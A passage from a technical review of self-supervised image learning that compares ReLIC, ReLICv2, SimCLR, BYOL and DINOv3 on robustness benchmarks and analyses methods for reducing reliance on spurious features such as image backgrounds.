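Compared with SimCLR, ReLIC without a target network is 4.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, and its corruption error is 11.1 points lower. The causal argument predicts this pattern, because ignoring style should help most when the style of the test images is unfamiliar. A version of the corruption score that first subtracts each network's clean error also fell, from 111.9 to 87.7, so ReLIC's slightly higher accuracy on clean images does not explain the result. ReLIC's advantage over BYOL is much smaller, at 0.8 points on ImageNet-R and 1.5 on corruption error. BYOL already has a pointwise term that penalises differences between views, so comparing similarity distributions may add little.

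ReLIC differs from SimCLR in more than the penalty. It draws a random subset of the batch as negatives, and its augmentations include solarisation, which SimCLR's do not. Its projection head has four hidden layers, and Mitrovic and colleagues tuned the depth and width. They also chose the final classifier's settings using four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C. This would favour ReLIC on ImageNet-C if they did not tune the classifiers for SimCLR and BYOL in the same way.

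Tomasev and colleagues compared the methods again after only 100 epochs. They also gave SimCLR ReLICv2's additions to ReLIC: four large and two small views, and saliency masks that replace the background with grey.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy after 100 epochs |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 64.5 |
| SimCLR with ReLICv2's views and masks | 66.2 |
| ReLIC | 61.1 |
| ReLICv2 | 67.5 |

ReLIC is 3.4 points behind SimCLR here, although it was ahead after long training. Tomasev and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that ReLIC's target network starts with random weights and changes slowly, so its early targets contain little useful information. ReLICv2's target network also changes slowly, but ReLICv2 makes 24 comparisons per image at each step instead of ReLIC's two, so it may learn more in the same number of epochs.

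The extra views and masks added 6.4 points to ReLIC's score but only 1.7 to SimCLR's. Tomasev and colleagues conclude from this that invariance plays a crucial role. But much of ReLIC's gain makes up for its low starting score. When both methods have the same views and masks, ReLICv2 leads SimCLR by 1.3 points. That lead has several possible causes, because ReLICv2 also has a target network, an extra predictor and fewer negatives.

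Neither ReLIC paper seems to report the cleanest test, which would set the penalty's weight to zero and change nothing else. The closest substitute is the gain Wei and colleagues measured when they added CO2's similar penalty to MoCo and MoCo v2. Excluding ReLIC's poor result after 100 epochs, these comparisons suggest that the penalty adds 0.5 to 3 points to ordinary accuracy.

**Views and masks.** Most of ReLICv2's improvement over ReLIC comes from the extra views. In runs of 1,000 epochs without masks, increasing the number of large views from two to four added 0.7 points to ReLIC's 74.8%, and two small views added another 1.3. This gives 76.8%, so masks account for only the last 0.3 points of ReLICv2's 77.1%. With two large views and no small ones, adding masks raised accuracy by 0.5 points, to 75.3%. The smaller gain alongside the extra views suggests that small crops and masks overlap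 slightly, though a difference of 0.2 points may be noise. Tomasev and colleagues had suggested that the two reinforce each other, since both remove background.

The choice of augmented views can matter more than the choice of loss. SwAV, which assigns images to clusters, scored 70.1% with SimCLR's augmentations and 75.3% with its own stronger ones. For this reason, Mitrovic and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of losses requires the same architecture and augmentations. ReLICv2 beat NNCLR, one of the two best earlier methods, by 1.5 points, but this comparison does not meet that standard because NNCLR does not use ReLICv2's small crops or masks.

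### Supervised training

With a ResNet-50, ReLICv2 reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained with cross-entropy on the labels. Tomasev and colleagues describe ReLICv2 as the first self-supervised method to beat the standard supervised baseline consistently across ResNets of different sizes. On the six larger networks, its lead ranged from 0.2 points on ResNet-152 to 1.2 on a double-width ResNet-50. ReLICv2's scores still depend on labels, because linear evaluation trains the final classifier on all of ImageNet's labels. The supervised ResNet-50 did slightly better, 93.7% to 93.3%, when the right class only had to be among the top five predictions.

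The supervised baseline could have been stronger. It used SimCLR's augmentations, although Chen and colleagues had found that supervised networks do better with weaker colour distortion. Gentler augmentation might therefore be enough for it to match ReLICv2. Tomasev and colleagues also left out the improved recipe for training supervised ResNets that Wightman and colleagues published in 2021.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, offer an explanation of why augmentation can be too strong. They bound the gap between training loss and test loss with three terms: how far the augmented data depart from the original data, how much the trained model depends on particular training examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of augmentations. Stronger augmentation can reduce the second term but increase the other two, so moderate augmentation works best.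 Their analysis covers augmentation in general, not self-supervised losses.

Self-supervised training has a much clearer advantage when labels are scarce. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, ReLICv2 reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for supervised training on the same labels. With 10% of the labels, the scores were 72.4% and 56.4%. Most of this advantage does not depend on the similarity penalty. Without it, SimCLR reached 48.3% with 1% of the labels and 65.6% with 10%, and C-BYOL, a variant of BYOL, beat ReLICv2 with 1% of the labels, at 60.6%.

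#### Tests on unfamiliar images

Tomasev and colleagues tested the encoders on several image datasets without further training. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected to resemble the original test set, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects from different viewpoints and against different backgrounds. All scores in the table are accuracies, including those for ImageNet-C.

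| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5 | 65.1 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 6.1 | 26.6 |
| SimCLR | 69.3 | 53.2 | 31.1 | 18.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 23.0 |
| ReLIC | 74.8 | 63.1 | 44.5 | 23.8 | 9.1 | 23.8 |
| ReLICv2 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 25.9 |

ReLICv2 does better than supervised training when tested on corrupted images and sketches, about the same on ImageNet-R, and slightly worse on ObjectNet. ObjectNet is the most relevant of these tests to spurious backgrounds, so this result is disappointing for a method that masks backgrounds in training. ReLICv2 improved on ReLIC by 2.1 points on ObjectNet, but it also improved by 2.3 points on ordinary ImageNet, so the ObjectNet gain may reflect a generally better encoder.

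On ImageNet-C, ReLICv2 beat the supervised network on 12 of the 15 corruptions. More than half of its average lead comes from two of them, altered contrast and pixelation. On contrast, ReLICv2 scored 60.0% and the supervised network 40.6%. SimCLR, which has no invariance penalty, trailed the supervised network on the other 14 corruptions but scored 53.9% on contrast. Most of the advantage on contrast therefore probably comes from the augmentations, which include random changes of contrast. ReLICv2 did worse than the supervised network on glass blur, zoom blur and elastic distortion, which smear or warp shapes in ways that its augmentations do not.

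The two papers give different supervised scores on ImageNet-R. Mitrovic and colleagues list an error of 63.9%, or an accuracy of 36.1%, which is 12.3 points higher than ReLIC's. Tomasev and colleagues list an accuracy of 24.0%. The scores for SimCLR, BYOL and ReLIC are the same in both papers, and neither explains why the supervised score differs.

The discrepancy has at least two possible explanations. The supervised networks may differ, as they seem to on ImageNet-C, where supervised accuracy under Gaussian noise is 37.1% in the later paper but works out to about 29% in the earlier one. The scoring may also differ. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a classifier makes fewer mistakes when it chooses among those 200 than among all 1,000. If only the 36.1% was scored the easier way, the earlier comparison was unfair to ReLIC. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the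 ImageNet-R results are weak evidence that ReLIC or ReLICv2 matches supervised training.

#### Other training data and other tasks

Changing the training data can affect robustness more than changing the loss. When Tomasev and colleagues trained ReLICv2 on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, instead of ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 44.8% to at most 33.5% on ImageNet-C and from 25.9% to at most 21.3% on ObjectNet. Longer training on JFT-300M did not consistently help. They suggest that the test images differ more from JFT-300M than from ImageNet. So part of the robustness in the earlier table probably comes from training on images similar to those in the tests. When both methods were trained on JFT-300M, ReLICv2 still had higher ordinary ImageNet accuracy than BYOL, with 71.4% against 67.9% after the longest runs.

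ReLICv2's features also transferred well to new classification tasks. With the encoder frozen, it beat the supervised encoder on 8 of 11 datasets, and its average lead across all 11 was 3.5 points. The largest gains were 11.7 points on bird species, 8.4 on car models and 8.3 on food. The gain on birds is surprising, since the augmentations distort colour, which helps to identify species. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset, the average lead shrank to 0.6 points. Fine-tuning probably lets the supervised network recover features that it didn't need for predicting its original labels.

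### Atari games

Mitrovic and colleagues also tested ReLIC in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They used R2D2, an existing agent that learns to predict the future reward from each possible action. They added a second encoder to its usual network, trained that encoder only with a self-supervised loss, and gave its output to the agent as an extra input. Each agent trained on about 15 billion frames. The views were slightly shifted copies of a frame with small changes in brightness.

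The experiment covered 57 games. To put them on a common scale, the researchers compared each agent with random play and with an average human:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

The capped mean counts any score above 100 as 100, so a few very high scores cannot dominate it. CURL is a contrastive method designed for reinforcement learning. The last row shows an agent trained directly on altered frames with no self-supervised loss.

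| Added loss | Capped mean | Games above human level | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIC | 91.46 | 51 | 832.5 |
| CURL | 90.72 | 49 | 819.6 |
| BYOL | 89.43 | 49 | 483.4 |
| SimCLR | 88.76 | 49 | 592.8 |
| None, altered frames only | 80.60 | 34 | 132.2 |

The comparison with SimCLR comes closer to isolating the penalty than any of the ImageNet results. ReLIC and SimCLR had the same encoder, optimiser settings and temperature, and both had a target encoder and no projection head. ReLIC scored higher on 39 games and SimCLR on 11, and they tied on 7. This is fairly consistent evidence that the penalty helps, although the paper gives only an average score for each game, without a range over repeated runs.

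ReLIC's lead over CURL is much less secure. On Skiing, ReLIC scored −24,761 points, while random play scores −17,098. This puts ReLIC at about −60 on the common scale. The published capped mean matches the individual game scores only if this negative score is counted as zero. If it is counted in full, ReLIC's mean falls to 90.4, and CURL leads with 90.7.

None of these added losses improved on the original agent. In the published version of the paper, Mitrovic and colleagues note that R2D2 exceeds human level on 52 games alone and on 51 with ReLIC. They suspect that simply feeding both encoders' outputs to the agent reduces performance, and note that earlier reports of gains from such losses concern agents trained on very little data. The Atari results therefore support adding the penalty to a contrastive loss, but not adding either to a well-trained agent. The results do not measure out-of-distribution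 performance, because each agent was trained and tested on the same game.

### Predicting embeddings or pixels

The main results for ReLIC and ReLICv2 include no reconstruction method, so the comparison with reconstruction relies on theory and on work with other encoders. Balestriero and LeCun make the case against reconstruction in *How Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception* (2024). *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) argues that prediction in embedding space has provable benefits. A small linear model shows how such benefits can arise and when they disappear.

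Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, one for the animal, with variance $v_a$, and one for the background, with variance $v_b$. Each view adds random noise to both numbers. Let $r_a$ be the correlation between the animal's values in two views of the same image, and $r_b$ the same correlation for the background. A correlation near 1 means the augmentations hardly change the feature. The encoder is linear and can keep only one number.

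A reconstruction loss trains the encoder and a decoder to recover the original image from one view. If the encoder keeps no information about the image, the average squared error is $v_a+v_b$. Keeping the animal reduces this error by $v_a r_a$, and keeping the background reduces it by $v_b r_b$.

An embedding loss compares the embeddings of two views. To prevent collapse, suppose it requires the embedding to have a variance of 1 across images. The average squared distance between two views is then $2(1-r_a)$ if the encoder keeps the animal and $2(1-r_b)$ if it keeps the background. The two losses therefore prefer the animal under different conditions:

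$$\text{reconstruction: } v_a r_a>v_b r_b,\qquad \text{embedding prediction: } r_a>r_b$$

Reconstruction depends partly on how much each feature varies among images, while embedding prediction depends only on how well the augmentations preserve each feature. The table applies these conditions to four cases.

| Variance of animal and background | Correlation between views for animal and background | Reconstruction keeps | Embedding prediction keeps |
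|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.9 and 0.5 | Background | Animal |
| 9 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | Animal | Background |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | Animal | Animal |
| 1 and 9 | 0.5 and 0.9 | Background | Background |

The first case is like a picture of a small cow in a large pasture, with augmentations that change the pasture more than the cow. Embedding prediction then ignores the pasture, which is the spurious feature, but reconstruction encodes it because it accounts for most of the pixels. In the second case, the cow fills most of the picture, but the augmentations damage it more than the background, for example by cropping out its head and legs. Reconstruction is then the better choice.

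Embedding prediction works better when spurious features take up much of the image and researchers know how to alter them without harming the core feature. Reconstruction works better when the core feature accounts for most of the variation and researchers don't know which alterations are harmless. If all alterations affect both features equally, the embedding loss favors neither, while reconstruction still favors the one that varies more.

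Real encoders are less restricted than this model. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image and can store both animal and background, so the loss may have more effect on how prominently the encoder stores a feature than on whether the feature is stored. A nonlinear encoder can also compress a feature that covers many pixels, such as a uniform pasture, into a few numbers.

The choice of loss also depends on how the encoder will be used. In their review of earlier work, Siméoni and colleagues describe masked autoencoders, which reconstruct the hidden pixels of an image, as strong starting points for fine-tuning. They say later methods that predict embeddings instead of pixels learn more powerful, higher-level features. Such features are especially useful when the encoder stays frozen, because a linear classifier can do little to reorganise them. Vaish and colleagues combined the two approaches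 for medical scans.

### Frozen encoders in 2026

On the same tests, recent self-supervised encoders score far higher than ReLICv2 did. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet for each frozen encoder they compared, and chose its settings using ImageNet's own validation images. The table compares some of their results with ReLICv2's. PEcore and SigLIP 2 were trained on images paired with text, and ViT-22B was trained on labeled images.

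| Encoder | Training signal | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLICv2, ResNet-50 (2022) | Images only | 77.1 | 23.9 | 9.9 | 25.9 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO 7B | Images only | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| DINOv3 7B | Images only | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| PEcore | Images and text | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
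| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5 | 94.3 | – | 74.3 |

DINOv3 is within about a point of the best image-and-text encoder on all four tests. It also has the lowest error on ImageNet-C, at 19.6, compared with 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. DINOv3 scores higher than ViT-22B on ObjectNet but lower on ImageNet-R. The ViT-22B results come from a slightly different procedure, so small differences between ViT-22B and the other models mean little.

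Siméoni and colleagues say DINOv3 is the first self-supervised model to match supervised and image-and-text models at image classification. Tomasev and colleagues made a similar claim for ReLICv2 four years earlier, but they compared it with ResNets trained on ImageNet's labels, while DINOv3 was compared with models trained on billions of labelled or captioned images.

The progress since ReLICv2 does not show how much invariance losses help. DINOv3 trains without ReLIC's penalty, but it also has nearly 300 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50 and trained on more than 1,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains. Size alone does not explain its results, since Web-DINO has about as many parameters and scores 9.3 points lower on ObjectNet and 15.5 points lower on ImageNet-R.

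These encoders may also have trained on images more like the test images than ReLICv2 did. An encoder trained only on ImageNet learns mostly from photographs, while one trained on public web images has probably also learned from many drawings, paintings and objects in odd places. Siméoni and colleagues also mixed some ImageNet images into DINOv3's training data. High accuracy on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet could therefore come from broader training data as well as from ignoring spurious features.

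## Tests with a known spurious feature, and the cost of too much invariance

An encoder can lose accuracy on ObjectNet because it relies on backgrounds or because its training images rarely showed a chair from below, and the score does not distinguish the two. Accuracy on ordinary test images is even less informative, since a network that uses the background gets most of them right.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier can identify an image's class from context alone, using a self-supervised encoder's embeddings. They trained the encoder with SimSiam, a method without negatives, on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. The classifier scored 79.5% on the original test images and 53.5% after they greyed out the object and its bounding box. Guessing would give about 7%.

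### Planted correlations

To find out which feature a network uses, researchers build datasets in which they control the correlation. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) gives the number of images in each group.

| Group | Training | Test |
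|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Water bird on water | 1,018 | 642 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right. On the test images it gets 50%, misclassifying every land bird on water and every water bird on land, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Average accuracy is less sensitive to failure on a single group. A network that misclassifies all the water birds on land and nothing else still averages 88.9%.

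Other datasets use the same design. In coloured versions of the MNIST digits, colour predicts the class during training. Spurious CIFAR-10 adds coloured lines to photographs. CelebA uses an existing correlation in its photographs between gender and blond hair, and MetaShift uses one between pets and indoor or outdoor scenes.

These tests detect only the spurious feature that someone has labeled, and their scores depend heavily on the setup. Hamidieh and colleagues report that SimCLR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 43.8% when they train the encoder on Waterbirds from random weights, and 78.8% when they use an encoder trained on ImageNet. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.2% for the same method. Only comparisons within one paper are therefore informative.

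### Which images the augmentations connect

Hamidieh and colleagues argue that contrastive training tends to group images by background, even when every combination of animal and background is equally common. They attribute this to cropping, which can reduce photos of a cow and a camel on pasture to nearly identical patches of grass but seldom makes a cow on pasture look like a cow on a beach.

In their simplified model, the chance that augmentation produces a given pair of views depends only on what the views share. Let this chance be ρ if they share both animal and ground, α if they share only the ground, β if they share only the animal, and γ if they share neither. A variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse then gives each image one coordinate for the ground and one for the animal, with sizes

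$$\text{ground: }\sqrt{\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma},\qquad \text{animal: }\sqrt{\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma}$$

These formulas use α and β as Hamidieh and colleagues define them, though their proof swaps the two. If the four chances are in the ratio 10:4:2:1, the relative sizes are 3.3 for the ground's coordinate and 2.6 for the animal's.

A classifier trained on labels that are balanced across backgrounds can still use the animal's coordinate, even though it is smaller than the background's. The argument is more convincing when the labels are skewed, or when the encoder can keep only a few features and drops the weakest.

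To test whether α exceeds β, Hamidieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart, using the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They then tested the classifiers on augmented images. The error rate, in per cent, estimates how often augmentation makes two groups indistinguishable.

| Dataset | Groups share neither | Groups share only the class | Groups share only the spurious feature |
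|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.8 | 11.2 | 25.3 |
| Coloured digits | 6.8 | 8.3 | 31.6 |
| MetaShift | 5.0 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| CelebA | 2.8 | 3.7 | 10.4 |

The order is the same on all four datasets, though the gap on MetaShift is small. The measurement also depends on CLIP. If CLIP's features represent backgrounds more clearly than bird species, the classifiers will confuse species more often, regardless of the augmentations.

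A simpler reason to expect the encoders to use colour in the coloured digits is that Hamidieh and colleagues left colour distortion out of the training augmentations. Both views of a red digit were therefore red, and the loss did not penalise the encoder for using colour.

### Changing how often the network sees each image

Resampling is a standard remedy in supervised learning. If images of cows on beaches are rare, we can show them to the network more often, or show it fewer images of cows on pasture. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this in self-supervised training, using group labels that would normally be unavailable. They upsampled the rare groups, downsampled the common ones, or matched the group proportions in the validation data. They always trained the final classifier on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for SimSiam.

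| Dataset | Original | Matched to validation data | Downsampled | Upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Coloured digits | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |

Nine of the 15 resampled runs did worse than the original. Resampling changes how often the network sees a cow on a beach but not how the two views of that cow differ, so the augmentations still connect images with the same type of ground.

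Lack of data may also explain some of the failures. Reducing every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest leaves only about 224 images. The original Waterbirds encoder also averaged 50.7% on a two-class task, so it had learned almost nothing about birds that resampling could improve.

Zhu and colleagues resample images by learning speed, without using group labels. They found that an image's two views become similar sooner when the image fits a spurious correlation, so they treat slow learning as a sign that an image breaks one.

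The contrastive loss helps explain why an easy feature suppresses others. Its derivative with respect to the similarity of the correct match is $-(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability of that match and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, this is −1.08 when $p$ is 0.46 but only −0.04 when $p$ is 0.98. Once an easy feature identifies most matches, little gradient remains for learning a harder one. The images that break the correlation still have a high loss, but they are too few to change the average much.

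Their method, LA-SSL, keeps a running average $s_i$ of the similarity between the views of image *i*. After a warm-up period, it samples the image with a probability proportional to

$$h(s_i)=\max\left(0,\;s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\right)$$

The threshold $s^*$ is a chosen percentile of the similarities, and γ here sets how strongly the method favours slow images. If $s^*$ is 0.5 and γ is 2, an image with similarity 0.4 has weight 0.7, and one with similarity 0.7 has weight 0.1. The method skips any image with similarity 0.75 or above until its similarity falls or the threshold rises.

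Zhu and colleagues tested LA-SSL on corrupted CIFAR-10, where the type of corruption matches the class in most training images but is random in the test set. The columns give the share of training images in which the two match.

| Method | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 23.0 |
| SimCLR with LA-SSL | 48.0 | 40.5 | 31.6 | 24.2 |

The gain shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2 as the exceptions become rarer. Zhu and colleagues also claim to beat JTT, a supervised method that gives more weight to misclassified examples, but they seem to list JTT's scores in reverse order. If so, LA-SSL leads at the first three levels, but JTT scores slightly higher at the 99.5% level, with 24.7%.

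LA-SSL also improved three other self-supervised methods at every level of correlation. At 95% correlation, the gains were 3.7 points for Barlow Twins, 2.8 for SimSiam and 1.9 for DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3. DINO without LA-SSL scored 52.8%, well above SimCLR with it, so the choice of method mattered more than the sampling.

The improvement on real images was modest. Among men in CelebA, the classifier's recall for blond hair rose from 37.2% to 38.9%, and its precision rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. In a chest X-ray dataset, recall for identifying healthy patients over 90 rose from 31.6% to 34.8%, and precision rose from 37.4% to 40.0%.

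All these gains come from sampling, since the loss and the augmentations stayed the same. They do not necessarily contradict the failures of ordinary resampling, because both approaches helped on CelebA, the only dataset the two papers share, and LA-SSL adjusts its sampling weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. But learning speed is an imperfect guide, since blurred or cluttered images may also be slow to learn.

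Zhu and colleagues also examined how embeddings vary across images. When the spurious correlation was stronger, more of the variation lay along a few directions, which makes other features harder for a linear classifier to pick up. LA-SSL spread the variation more evenly.

Qiang and colleagues match the images within each batch on the spurious feature. If every animal in a batch stands on pasture, the background cannot help the encoder tell them apart, so the encoder has to use other features to reduce the contrastive loss.

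Their causal analysis treats each pair of views as a class of its own. One view, the anchor $x^{\text{label}}$, plays the role of the label, and the other view $x^+$ depends on the anchor and on a hidden spurious variable $s$. The relation between $s$ and the anchor may differ from batch to batch. Qiang and colleagues want batches in which the two are independent:

$$p(x^+,x^{\text{label}},s)=p(x^+\mid x^{\text{label}},s)\,p(x^{\text{label}})\,p(s)$$

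They prove that a model trained on such batches has the lowest possible loss in the worst environment. The proof assumes that one can recover both $s$ and the anchor from $x^+$, and that the environments vary enough for any model that relies on $s$ to do worse than guessing in at least one of them.

Nobody observes $s$, so the method has to estimate it. First, a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few random variables, learns how $s$ relates to the anchor. For each image, the method then computes the probability of each anchor given the image's estimated $s$. Finally, it picks an image at random and fills the batch with the images whose probabilities are most similar to that image's.

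If the matches are perfect, the batch has the required independence. In practice they are approximate, and the theory does not quantify how much is lost. The paper estimates that the computation needed for matching grows with the square of the number of training images.

| Test | SimCLR | SimCLR with matching | MAE | MAE with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2 | 78.0 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
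| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Coloured digits | 12.7 | 23.5 | 15.1 | 24.9 |

MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by reconstruction. Matching helped both methods, but a worst-group accuracy of 24.9% is about half the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier must still have relied heavily on the background.

These gains also come from sampling, with the loss and augmentations unchanged, but the causal explanation is less certain. Matched images probably resemble one another, and similar negatives can improve contrastive training for reasons unrelated to causality. That would not explain the gains for MAE, whose loss handles each image separately, so that matching can only change how often and in what order the network sees the images. A control that matches the images in each batch on something other than $s$ would help settle the question.

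Qiang and colleagues ruled out one other explanation for the improvement from matching, that the autoencoder's weights simply gave SimCLR a better starting point. On ImageNet, SimCLR scored 70.2% by itself, 68.7% when it started from those weights, and 73.3% with matching.

### Changing what the pair shows

Hamidieh and colleagues' remedy, LateTVG, changes the second view inside the network. It uses a copy of the encoder with the smallest weights in the last few layers set to zero. One augmented view goes through the normal encoder and the other through the pruned copy, and the usual loss pulls the two embeddings together.

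Hamidieh and colleagues expect the pruned copy to lose the features the last layers have learned for separating groups of images. Training the encoder to match this copy should then push it towards features that survive pruning. The method needs no group labels for training, although they used worst-group accuracy to choose among pruning settings.

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, average of five best settings |
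|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| Coloured digits | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The last column is the safer guide to worst-group accuracy. On MetaShift, Hamidieh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average accuracy of 70.1% for the best setting. A classifier's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy, so the two figures must come from different encoders or include an error. Even so, the average over five settings beats SimSiam on four of the five datasets.

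This gain comes from a new kind of view, since the loss is unchanged, but pruning did not clearly remove the spurious feature. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their connectivity test on the learned embeddings. On Waterbirds, confusion between different types of bird on the same background barely fell, from 44.9% to 44.6%, while confusion between birds of the same type on different backgrounds rose from 9.4% to 13.5%. The encoder brought birds of the same type closer together but left different types on the same background almost as close as before.

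Yadav and colleagues change the spurious feature itself, the background. They use one network to find the animal, a second to trace its outline, and an image generator to paint a new background around it. They place each bird in the Waterbirds training set on ocean, lake, mountain and forest-floor backgrounds. They then train the encoder for 10 epochs with SimCLR's contrastive loss, taking the two views of each bird from pictures with different backgrounds. ReLICv2 uses the same idea, but its replacement background is a less realistic grey.

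The method relies on labels throughout. The first network needs the class name to find the animal. After the contrastive stage, Yadav and colleagues fine-tune the encoder with GroupDRO, a supervised method that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss and therefore needs group labels. The encoder also starts from weights trained on ImageNet. The table shows their results on Waterbirds.

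| Training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 70.8 | 91.6 |
| GroupDRO on the original images | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Generated images and GroupDRO, without the contrastive stage | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| Full method | 92.5 | 95.4 |

The full method improves on ordinary training by 21.7 points, but GroupDRO alone gains 20.8. Removing the cross-variant contrastive stage lowers performance by 2.9 points, while using the same learning rate in every layer lowers it by 6.7. The contrastive stage therefore accounts for at most a few points of the gain over ordinary training.

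That gain of a few points depends on both the loss and the views. The loss is the ordinary contrastive one, applied to a new kind of pair. Yadav and colleagues did not test the same generated images with both views taken from a single picture. That test would show whether the changing background matters or whether any extra contrastive training would help.

Without the contrastive stage, GroupDRO did worse on the generated images than on the original ones. Mislabeled groups may be one reason. According to the paper's text, a generated image belongs to the group of its new background, which would give about 2,200 water birds on land. But the paper reports 280, exactly five times the original 56, which is the count that would result if every generated image kept the group of its source. If the training code assigned groups this way, GroupDRO was balancing the wrong groups.

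On MetaShift, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for GroupDRO and 78.3% for the best competing method that Yadav and colleagues list. On NICO++, where the task was to tell foxes from wolves in unfamiliar scenes, it scored 87.4% and the best alternative scored 87.3%, each with a standard deviation of almost 4 points.

The choice of pair also explains a negative result from a bachelor's thesis. In *Evaluation of Similarity Loss on Out of Distribution generalization of Neural Networks*, Bakker (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs, with a separate set of backgrounds for each digit, and added a loss that pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label. Moderate weights on this loss made no significant difference to out-of-distribution accuracy in five runs each. As Bakker points out, images with the same label often shared a background,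 so the loss pulled together images with matching backgrounds as well as matching digits.

### Too much invariance

A loss that removes variation can also remove information that a task needs. When Xiao and colleagues added rotation to MoCo's augmentations, the encoder scored nearly 18 points lower at recognising an image's orientation. That drop was predictable because the augmentation altered the feature that the test measured. LateTVG's results on Hard ImageNet show a less obvious harm.

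| Encoder | Original images | Object in grey | Bounding box in grey | Object covered with surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 79.5 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 |
| LateTVG, mildest effect | 78.0 | 59.5 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| LateTVG, strongest effect | 68.4 | 50.7 | 42.4 | 44.7 |

Hamidieh and colleagues read the lower scores in the last three columns as evidence that the encoder relies less on context. The mildest setting supports this reading, since accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the original images and by up to 6.0 when the object was missing. In the strongest setting, accuracy fell by 11.1 points both on the original images and on those with the object's bounding box greyed out, so the gap between the two scores stayed at 26.0 points. The encoder had lost information from the context, or become weaker in general, without getting better at recognising the object.

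*DivIL* (2025) calls a related problem over-invariance and studies it in invariant learning methods such as IRM. These methods can discard details of the core features along with the spurious features when there are few environments and the penalty is strong. The proposed remedy adds an unsupervised contrastive loss, which rewards the network for keeping examples distinct, and randomly masks some features. The paper tests this remedy with six models on 12 datasets covering several types of data.

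A small model shows how an invariance loss distorts the distances between embeddings. Suppose an encoder stores a feature with strength *w*, and the rest of the objective would keep *w* at 1. Let *v* be the average squared difference in that feature between the two views, and let λ be the weight of a pointwise invariance term. The encoder minimises

$$(1-w)^2+\lambda v w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+\lambda v}$$

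Distances between images along that feature shrink by the factor *w*. The table uses λ = 3 and invented values of *v* for bird photographs, with augmentations that distort colour strongly and shape slightly but leave the type of ground unchanged.

| Feature | Difference between views, *v* | Share of the distance that remains, *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Plumage colour | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outline | 0.1 | 0.77 |
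| Type of ground | 0 | 1 |

Two species that differ only in colour end up a quarter as far apart as before, while the distance between two photographs with different ground doesn't change. A classifier could still separate the species if the embeddings contained no noise, but a search for the most similar images would now be more likely to return pictures with the same ground. Raising λ makes this worse, because it further shrinks the distances based on colour and outline but not those based on the ground.

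### Keeping some of the variation

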